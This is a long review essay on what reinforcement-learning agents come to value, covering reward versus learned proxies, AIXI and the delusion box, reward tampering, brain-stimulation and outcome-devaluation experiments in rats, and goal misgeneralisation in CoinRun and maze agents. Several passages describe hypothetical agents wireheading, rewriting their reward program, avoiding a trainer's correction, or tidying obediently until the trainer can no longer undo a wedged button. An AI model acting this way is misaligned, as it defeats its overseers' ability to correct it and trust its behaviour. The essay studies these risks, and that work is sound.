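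*Convergence Towards World-Models* makes the related claim that a new habit aimed at the reward itself can never displace an old habit that controls a good proxy, because the old habit already earns most of the available reward. "Never" is too strong for the softmax model, where Barzdukas and colleagues proved that any option that earns less reward than the best one eventually disappears. But if the proxy earns almost as much as the best option, developers may stop training long before the old habit disappears.

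*Value Formation* argues similarly that once the planner's merged goal agrees with reward in 95% of cases, further training will mostly make the agent better at achieving that goal and do little to correct it. A commenter pointed out that if the habits already earn nearly all the reward, training would do little to make the planner infer goals from them. Ruthenis answered that this is true only of an agent trained in one setting. Someone who always lives in the same society can simply follow its customs, but someone who keeps moving between societies does better by working out that the customs exist to make people happy. Inferring and merging goals would therefore require varied training, the same condition that might favour reasoning about reward.

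### What if the world model comes first?

*Convergence Towards World-Models* argues that proxies have an advantage because the agent's habits and world model develop together, and it learns to control good proxies long before it represents the events that determine its reward. The essay accepts that an agent with a complete world model could in principle work out the reward function and maximise it. A later correction adds that if better habits could always replace older ones, the agent would probably wirehead, because it could aim at the reward signal itself and bypass the events meant to produce it.

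Pretraining brings a language model closer to this situation, because the model learns about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. But the model also has many habits, such as those for writing code, and a planner that pursued reward without using them would still waste the knowledge they contain.

However, these habits came from predicting text, whereas the habits in Ruthenis's model came from earning reward. A planner that tried to infer the purpose of habits learned from text might find the aims of the people who wrote it, or the aim of continuing a document plausibly, rather than a proxy for reward. Ruthenis's model therefore gives no clear prediction for language models, and its argument for proxies is strongest for an agent that starts from random weights.

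### A planner inside a Sokoban agent

Experiments support the claim that training can produce a planner without engineers designing one. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a model-free Sokoban agent, trained for 250 million steps with no built-in model of the game.

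The researchers looked for two concepts in the network's internal activity. For each square, the first is whether the agent will step onto it again and from which direction, and the second is whether the agent will push a box off it and which way. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activity at one square, to predict both. These probes did much better than similar ones that saw only the board, which suggests that the network itself computes its future moves.

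The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent appeared to extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and to change a path that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before starting, its plans matched its later moves more closely.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added patterns of similar size from randomly initialised probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when they intervened on each of the network's three layers.

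| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random probes, but the trained probes did better on average in every case. Planning appeared gradually. Over the first 50 million training steps, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode the two concepts well.

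Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out the mechanism in a Sokoban network that was also trained without a built-in model. Some of its connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

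These networks contain something like Ruthenis's planner and part of the world model it needs. But their planning is specific to Sokoban, and neither study found a planner that inferred goals from older habits. The experiments also don't show what the agents value. Bush and colleagues changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. Their agent received only the board as input, so it had no separate reward signal to plan towards.

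### What a capable agent has to encode

A theorem more generally supports the idea that capable agents acquire world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an instruction, such as "go to the bin, then the sink, then the charger". A goal's *depth* is its number of steps. The agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

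The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its environment has a finite number of situations, it can get from any one to any other, and the probabilities never change. Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one situation to another. Someone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

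√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose a robot's grip on a wet can holds with probability 0.8, and δ is 0.1. The maximum error is about 0.19 for a robot competent up to depth 11, and about 0.06 for one competent up to depth 101. An agent that can carry out longer instructions must therefore encode more accurate information about its world.

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of incompatible goals. For example, the robot can aim to raise its left arm and then have at most 60 of its next 100 grips hold, or to raise its right arm and then have more than 60 hold. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal, so here it raises its right arm. As the threshold increases, it switches to its left arm at around 80, which reveals that a grip has about an 80% chance of holding.

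The result doesn't apply to agents that only need to achieve a goal with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

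*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. The extension assumes that the agent's goals concern the real situation. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know the underlying world. A robot told to get trash into the bin may therefore have to learn more about the room than one told to produce a particular camera image.

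The theorem supports only part of Ruthenis's account. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can implicitly contain one. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. A large set of separate heuristics could satisfy the theorem if together they were competent enough, but Ruthenis's planner needs a shared model that it can use.

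The theorem also doesn't show what an agent values, because the experimenter supplies every goal. A robot that can fill the bin or press the button on request must know a lot about both, but that knowledge doesn't determine which it would do without instructions. Richens and colleagues compare their method with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its world. Even if the agent behaves optimally, researchers must observe it in several different environments to identify its goal fully this way.

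## What do planning agents and animals value?

The agents that Richens and colleagues studied got their goals from an experimenter. An agent that plans for itself has to compare the futures it predicts, so some part of it must score them, and what the agent values depends on what that part measures. Engineers can look this up in a planner they designed, but experimenters have to work it out for an animal from how it behaves when they change its circumstances.

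### Scoring plans by predicted reward

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, discards the programs that conflict with its experience so far, and gives each remaining one a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. An explanation that is one bit longer therefore counts half as much. Using these weights, AIXI predicts the results of every possible course of action and picks the one with the highest expected value of

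r(now) + r(next step) + ... + r(last step of its life)

where r is the reward at each step. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an approximation that learned Pac-Man and a simple form of poker from scratch.

Suppose AIXI controls the trash robot and can read the number in the file. The sum it maximizes doesn't include trash, so AIXI bins trash only while that is the best way to raise the number. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that taking control of the button raises the number more effectively than working out what the person at the button wants. AIXI therefore values the signal by construction. Cohen's argument about the box and the camera describes how such an agent could find out which signal it values.

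Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out when such an agent would choose to deceive itself. In their argument, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises, the agent may have access to a "delusion box" that alters its observations so that its reward is always 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and suppose tidying without using the box earns 0.9 per step. Using the box is then worth at least P. Tidying is worth at most 0.9P + (1 − P), where the second term assumes the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is certain to be better once P exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the agent can bring P as close to 1 as necessary by exploring. The same happens for any tidying reward below 1, though the threshold rises as that reward approaches 1.

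*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, represents the temptation to tamper with rewards as a special tile in a grid. An agent that steps on the tile can replace all its later rewards with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10^16.

Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not "take drugs" (hack its reward system), because an early death would cut off its later rewards. This deterrent protects the designers only if tampering harms the agent. A robot that can wedge its reward button down without being damaged loses nothing by doing so. If the trainer would remove the wedge, the robot has a reason to tidy obediently until she can no longer remove it.

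AIXI's goal of maximizing reward is separate from its ability to predict. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with other functions of the agent's history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy exists for any such function that is continuous. A robot could therefore predict as well as AIXI and plan for something other than reward, such as a clean floor, but its designer would still have to describe a clean floor in terms of the robot's actions and observations.

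### Scoring plans with today's reward function

Now suppose the trainer replaces her button with a program that looks at the camera picture and gives one point for each piece of trash in the bin. The bin is empty, and the robot expects to put eight pieces in it. It could instead hold up to the camera a photograph of a bin with twenty pieces in it, or rewrite the program to return 1,000 whatever the picture shows. The table shows each plan's score under three scoring methods.

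| Plan | The number the program will return | Today's program, applied to the predicted picture | Today's counting rule, applied to the predicted room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hold up the photograph | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rewrite the program | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that uses the first column is a reward maximiser like AIXI, and it rewrites the program. A robot that uses either of the other columns has no incentive to do this, because it judges the future with its current program, which would give a low score to an afternoon spent rewriting code while the bin stayed empty.

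Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this design in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, calls it current-reward-function optimisation. An agent of this kind adds up the scores that its current reward function gives to future situations, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser uses the scores that future reward functions will give them.

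This leaves open what the robot does when the trainer wants to change the program herself. Suppose the program counts only cans, and she plans to make it count only bottles. If the robot foresees that it will then stop collecting cans, it has a reason to avoid her, since the current program gives no points for bottles. The designers can instead make the robot plan as if it would go on collecting cans even after the change. It then has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. Once she has made the change, the robot collects bottles.

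Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by altering the function so that both objects earn points, then collecting both. An agent that foresees the effect of a correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores this effect accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, but it also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

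These results depend on assumptions that might not hold for a real robot. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If the trainer could read the robot's program and gave more freedom to robots with certain programs, the robot would have a reason to rewrite its own program to win her trust.

A robot that uses the middle column keeps its program intact but still holds up the photograph, because the program's only input is pictures. The proposed solution for the photograph is to apply the reward function to the robot's beliefs about the room. A robot that has just held a photograph up to its own camera should still believe that the bin is empty. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly, which may be difficult when they are patterns of activity in a neural network that keeps learning.

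Demski and Garrabrant were struck that this change of scoring completely removes an incentive that a reward maximiser would keep working around. But they also point out that if the score depends on what people want, the agent could still make people easier to satisfy, for example with a drug that makes them want only more of it. Similarly, a robot that scored plans by the trainer's satisfaction might find it easier to lower her standards than to clean the floor.

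### A score for every thought

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that learn and plan as he thinks brains do, describes a planner that differs from both AIXI and the current-reward-function design. According to his essay *Valence & Normativity*, one part of the brain produces thoughts, and another gives each thought a single number, its *valence*. If someone thinks "I'm going to get up" and the valence is positive, the thought persists and they probably get up. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and produces another, probably about staying in bed.

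The valence of a thought depends on which concepts are active in it, and Byrnes roughly models valence as a weighted average of those concepts' scores. The valence of imagining a teddy bear on a bed, for example, combines the brain's scores for that teddy bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on the bed. A concept with a high score raises the valence of any plan that includes it. If someone finds the thought of eating a sandwich for dinner attractive, they also find the thought of walking to a particular restaurant to eat one attractive, so they set off.

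The same model with invented numbers shows what the trash robot might do. Suppose its training has given a score of +4 to a full bin, +2 to a can, +1 to the button and −3 to a dirty floor, with equal weights. Carrying the can to the bin scores +3, the average of +4 and +2. Holding the button down all afternoon while the floor gets dirtier scores −1, the average of +1 and −3, so the robot carries the can to the bin. If training had given the button a score of +10, holding it down would score +3.5 and the robot would do that.

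The choice also depends on what the robot notices, because a planner of this kind scores only the thought it is having, whereas AIXI would take every consequence into account. If the robot thinks about the button and overlooks the floor, holding the button down scores +1 even with the original numbers. Byrnes gives the example of a trip to the gym, which seems attractive as a way of keeping a New Year's resolution and unattractive as a visit to somewhere loud, cold and smelly.

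A value function assigns these scores, and here it steers behaviour directly. In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes distinguishes it from the reward function, which in people is inborn and treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. The planner uses the value function to choose a plan, and the reward function corrects the value function afterwards. The two usually match in familiar situations but can differ over a plan the agent has never tried. If that plan is to edit the reward function, the correction comes too late to prevent the edit.

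On this account, an agent's values are the concepts its value function scores highly, and those scores depend on which concepts were credited for past rewards. Byrnes's account resembles shard theory in this respect, but it has one scoring system instead of many competing influences. On either account, the robot could come to value its trainer's approval.

### Does an agent learn what it values?

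In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell think a value function leaves out the important fact that people have beliefs about their own values and sometimes decide those beliefs were wrong, as when someone pursues something for years and then finds it disappointing. They propose that the brain treats reward as evidence about what the person values.

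Their example is a diner trying escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. It tastes good, so the diner concludes that escamoles are valuable. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers their estimate of the dish's value. On reflection, the diner decides that the disgust is probably just an automatic aversion to putting insects in one's mouth. It would have occurred whatever the diner's values were, so it is weak evidence about them, and the diner raises the estimate again.

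Values are then a hidden variable in a person's model of their own rewards. The brain assumes that its rewards come partly from what it values and partly from other causes, and tries to separate the two. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the sequel, compares this to watching an object on television. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer assumes the television is faulty, not that half the object has become a blue square. Similarly, someone who feels a drug rush can conclude that the drug is interfering with their rewards and that their values haven't changed.

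Wentworth and Lorell say that this is how people avoid wireheading, and they credit an idealised version of the model to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). But Everitt and Hutter prove that learning values from reward isn't enough to prevent wireheading. The first version of their agent treats every reward as an accurate measure of how good the situation is. Its expected utility then equals its expected reward, so it has the same incentive to wirehead as an ordinary reward maximiser.

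To remove the incentive, they restrict the agent to actions for which the rewards it expects to observe match the rewards implied by its beliefs about the true utility function. Suppose the trash robot is almost certain that wedging the button will produce a reward of 1, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that a dirty floor is worth 1. The two don't match, so the restriction rules out wedging the button. The designers don't have to list the forbidden actions, but they must give the robot suitable initial beliefs about what might be valuable.

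In Wentworth and Lorell's account, people have no such restriction. They are protected only when they recognise that something is distorting their rewards. Someone who had never heard of drugs might take the rush from one as good evidence that it was valuable.

Byrnes's main objection, in an exchange with Wentworth, concerns which part of the brain makes decisions. Some part must control action, so that a person does whatever it scores highly. If that part is a variable in the person's world model, something has to single it out from the other variables, and it isn't clear what would happen in a brain whose world model had no suitable variable. Byrnes instead places the value function in the striatum, a deep brain region, and the world model in the cortex. An adult's world model may also include a representation of the value function, but he says this is distinct from the value function itself,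 just as a mental representation of an arm is distinct from the arm. A fish or a small child may make choices without such a representation.

Wentworth acknowledged that he had many open questions about this, and guessed that the brain has some built-in structure for modelling values. He no longer thinks that estimates of value control decisions directly, because people sometimes do things that they know at the time go against their values. But he maintained that the mind contains only an estimate of the true values, not the values themselves, much as readers can learn facts about Harry Potter although he doesn't exist.

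One commenter on the sequel disputed the drug example. Some people say they love a drug and want more of it, and they don't regard the rush as interference. Someone whose allergy pill makes them sleepy may first blame the pill and then decide they just want to go to bed. On this view, people call a reward faulty when they dislike the idea of themselves pursuing it, and that dislike is just another valence.

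The dispute affects where a researcher should look for a network's values. They would look for whatever raises a plan's score on Byrnes's account, and for the network's model of its own rewards on Wentworth's, though a simple network may not have such a model. The dispute would be hard to settle by watching behaviour, because a new belief about where a reward comes from also creates a new thought, which Byrnes's value function can score differently.

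### Rats that pressed for brain stimulation

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment in which rats could deliver a reward signal, or something close to it, to their own brains. They implanted electrodes and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent most of their time pressing the lever, and one pressed it more than 7,000 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters disconnected the current, the rats soon stopped. Electrodes in some other areas had little effect or made the rats avoid the lever.

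Everitt and colleagues cite the experiment as a real case of wireheading and add that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The evidence about eating came later, in 1965, when Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats chose so much stimulation that they starved.

These experiments show that an animal can learn to pursue stimulation with no natural outcome attached, even when doing so kills it. But the rats started pressing the lever by accident or because the experimenters had first stimulated them, and the current then reinforced the pressing. Turner identified the same risk in a robot that presses its button while it is still naive. A rat that had never felt the current had no desire to find the lever, so the experiments don't show that ordinary learning, with food and water as rewards, makes rats value the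 reward signal itself.

It is also unclear why the rats kept pressing. The current might have felt pleasant, or it might have created an urge to press again without any pleasure. It might also have strengthened the pressing directly, as a training update does.

### Spoiling the food

A rat may press a lever that delivers food because it wants the food, or because past food has reinforced the habit. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) draws a related distinction between the expected value of actions and the reward of outcomes. She argues that neither fully captures what people and other animals value. Experimenters can separate the two by changing the outcome after the animal has learned the action, a method called *outcome devaluation*.

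Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then removed the lever and used lithium chloride to make the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer delivered food, so the rats could not learn from new rewards or new illness. Rats that had learned to avoid the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free ones.

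Pressing had earned the same rewards in both groups, so a habit based only on those rewards should have been equally strong in both. The difference implies that the pressing was goal-directed, meaning that the rats represented which food the lever produced and combined this with how much they now valued it.

With more practice, an action can become a habit that no longer depends on the value of its outcome. In 1982, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 food rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Researchers have had trouble producing the same shift in people by training them for longer.

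Outcome devaluation can't show whether an animal wants the outcome or the reward. After the food is devalued, a rat that chose actions by how much it wanted the outcome would press the lever less. So would a rat that chose actions by predicted reward, because it would expect the food to be unpleasant. If the rat keeps pressing, that is evidence of a habit rather than either kind of planning.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

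Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) used a reward that the rats had only ever found disgusting, a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea. A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered the solution into the rat's mouth. A different lever and sound came before a sugar solution. Pressing the levers had no effect on either delivery. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever.

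The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that made them severely salt-deficient, a state they had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared again but no solution followed. From the first presentations, the rats approached the salt lever and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever. They had not tasted the salt in their new state, so they had no chance to learn that it was now good.

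A stored estimate based on past reward can't explain this, because in all the rats' experience the salt lever had predicted something bad. The rats must have stored some information about what the lever predicted, such as the salty taste, and their brains must have re-evaluated it based on what their bodies now needed. This is similar to how the robot applies its current reward function to a predicted situation, except that the rat's reward function changes with the state of its body.

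This is evidence that value can attach to a represented outcome, but it doesn't show that the rats planned to get salt. They approached a cue that had no effect on the salt's delivery, and Robinson and Berridge interpret the result as a change in how much the cue attracted them. When rats have to work for food, a change in hunger may not change how much they value the food until they have eaten it in the new state. Bernard Balleine showed in 1992 that rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry did not press less when they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full.

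In the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, one commenter thought it more enlightening to say that the rats in the salt experiment always valued keeping their bodies in balance than to say that they switched from hating salt to valuing it. The reply was that the right choice depends on which description summarises the rats' rewards more compactly. If one fixed value accounts for the rewards before and after the injection as well as two different values do, the rats' values didn't change. But a rat can keep its body in balance without representing balance, so a compact description of its rewards may not describe what guides its choices.

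### Pleasure, wanting and surprise

Turner wasn't sure how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. Experiments with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, suggest that they are different things. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that received fruit juice. The cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their activity dipped at the moment it was due. This pattern closely matches a *reward prediction error*, which in reinforcement learning is

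reward received + discount × value of the new situation − value of the previous situation

The reward prediction error signaled by dopamine, like the advantage in a policy gradient update, is zero when everything goes as expected. But a person can enjoy a cup of coffee that tastes exactly as they expected. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats still licked their lips at sugar after losing nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains, although they no longer sought out food and would have starved if they had not been fed by tube. The rats seemed to like sugar as much as before, even though they no longer wanted it. Someone who pursues pleasure is therefore not necessarily pursuing the signal that trains their brain.

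In addiction, wanting can increase while liking stays the same or declines. Berridge and Robinson think that addictive drugs make the brain's wanting system more sensitive to anything associated with the drug, which would explain why some people go to great lengths for a drug they say they no longer enjoy. These people may be responding to a cue or a strong urge, without any wish to raise a signal in their brains, even though their behaviour looks reward-directed.

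Other people refuse a drug that they expect to enjoy. Byrnes interprets this as a choice that follows the value function, even though the reward function would give a positive reward if the person took the drug. Some people even take medication to change how their bodies will respond. A person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. But as with Udell's heroin example, someone maximising reward over a lifetime might do the same.

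### How far the comparison extends to trained networks

Unlike most trained policies, the rats in these experiments still produced reward signals during the test, and their bodies could change what counted as rewarding. The trash robot may have no working reward function once training stops. It can't respond to a new need as the rats did unless training has built some equivalent into its weights.

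Evolution also gave the rats a reward function that detects salt and connects it to a particular bodily need. The salt result may depend on that specialised reward function, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning in general produces values that adjust so quickly. Engineers usually write an AI's reward function for a task or train it on human ratings, and neither process resembles the evolution of an appetite for salt.

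A network trained by policy gradients doesn't necessarily have a separate part that scores plans. Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentives that a design creates for an agent that optimises its stated objective, but not whether a trained network would adopt that objective or develop another. If training builds a planner inside the network, that planner might score futures by predicted reward, by their resemblance to outcomes that earned reward, or by a mixture of learned associations.

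Language models also differ from animals in how they come to imitate. Byrnes explains that during pretraining, seeing that the next letter is "a" directly trains the model to output "a" in that context. A person who watches someone act learns to predict the action, but imitates it only if they want to. Byrnes therefore thinks pretrained models get much of their behavior from the people whose text they learned from, without having to acquire a desire to imitate them. A rat's history of rewards is a poor guide to where such a model's values came from, though outcome devaluation could still help distinguish the model's habits from its goals.

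## What do small agents trained from scratch pursue?

A small network trained from random weights has no human text to imitate and no inherited appetites, so whatever it pursues must come from its rewards, its surroundings and the way it processes what it sees. Researchers can train hundreds of these agents, then separate things that always went together in training to see which one the agents pursue. Experimenters used a similar method with rats, spoiling a food to find out why a rat was pressing its lever.

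### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on this game, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues something other than what earned the reward.

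An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often on the way. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it at test. A few such levels may be enough because a rare failure produces a much larger update than another success does. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Agents needed more variety in a maze game where they had to find a piece of cheese. They kept using its usual location as a guide until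 the region where it could appear was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun policy with its value function's forecast of reward. The forecast was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The policy kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there, even though the forecast peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent steering by predicted reward should have stopped at that peak or come back to it.

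The policy was therefore not following the reward forecast by the agent's own value function. This isn't strong evidence about motives, because PPO doesn't use the value function to choose actions. The result also makes it doubtful that the agent valued an outcome. It may have had only a heuristic for moving right.

In two other games, the agents behaved more as if they were pursuing an object. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Other agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen,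 which showed how many keys it was carrying.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

This kind of behavioural test doesn't reveal what inside the network guides the agent. For *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Alex Turner, looked inside one of the cheese-seeking agents. In training, its cheese had always been in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

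The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes split predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. If the agent were weighing the length of the trip, only the number of steps would matter. Cheese that looks close seems to trigger cheese-seeking, which matches shard theory's description of a shard.

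About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the parting square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

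Next they picked a square and set the matching point in one channel to +5.5, changing only one number out of 32,768. The agent often went to that square instead of the real cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

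They also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect.

This is the same mechanistic test as shifting the trash robot's pattern for the bin, and the maze agent at least partly passes it. A represented location guides its movements, so its pursuit of cheese is closer to a learned value than the CoinRun agent's run to the right. The maze agent also has a second target, the corner, and its choice between the two depends on the maze.

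### Training on one object after another

Developers usually train a modern system in several stages with different rewards, but the maze agent was trained in only one stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's first target when the agent learns a second. Their agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, in red, blue or black.

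Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy on a different red or black object for another 3 million steps. This produced 108 agents, 96 of which had two stages of training. They later trained more agents in mazes that also contained an unrewarded object, for a total of 298.

At test, each agent faced two objects at once, with 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to reach. The training rewards didn't determine what an agent should do in these tests, but its choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored the objects in the way that chess ratings score players. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

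Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agents had preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so shape isn't always the stronger influence. The feature an agent pursues probably depends on what its network detects most easily in those images.

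Values learned in the first stage of training survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although it had received no reward for either in 3 million steps. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature grew much less. For example, after training on red crosses, an agent that had first learned to pursue a red object of another shape cared far less about crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

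### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises this sum until it reaches a fixed target, and features that the network picks up more easily take a larger share of the increase. If features don't affect one another, the rule is

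increase in a feature's value = (target − object's current value) × feature's strength / total strength of the object's features

The fitted model has a target of about 1.43 and strengths of about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The table shows what the simplified rule gives with these numbers when every value starts at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
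|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 because it is red. Only 0.63 is left to gain, and part of that goes to red, so the value of crosses reaches just 0.42. An expected reward changes values little, so an agent that already goes to red crosses because they are red has little left to learn from being rewarded for it. The agent in the third row still values diamonds more than crosses, even though it trained on crosses last.

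The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Given only an agent's training history, it identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage was right in 77%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87%. An agent's history therefore matters, but the order of the stages adds little on average. The model also made useful predictions about two-stage agents when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents. However, they trained each agent only once and used one type of network and one type of task.

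In Brown and Young's mazes, a feature common to both tasks grew stronger at the expense of features specific to the second. This bears on the argument that varied training favours reasoning about reward, which all tasks have in common. If a network could represent "whatever will be rewarded" and use it to choose actions, the same process might strengthen that representation at every stage, but these agents had no such representation.

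### What the agents could observe

The networks in all these experiments received only a picture of the level or maze, with no button or grader in it. Their actions could change the reward only by changing what happened in the game. Even if training had favoured pursuing the reward signal, the policy would have had no information about the signal to act on.

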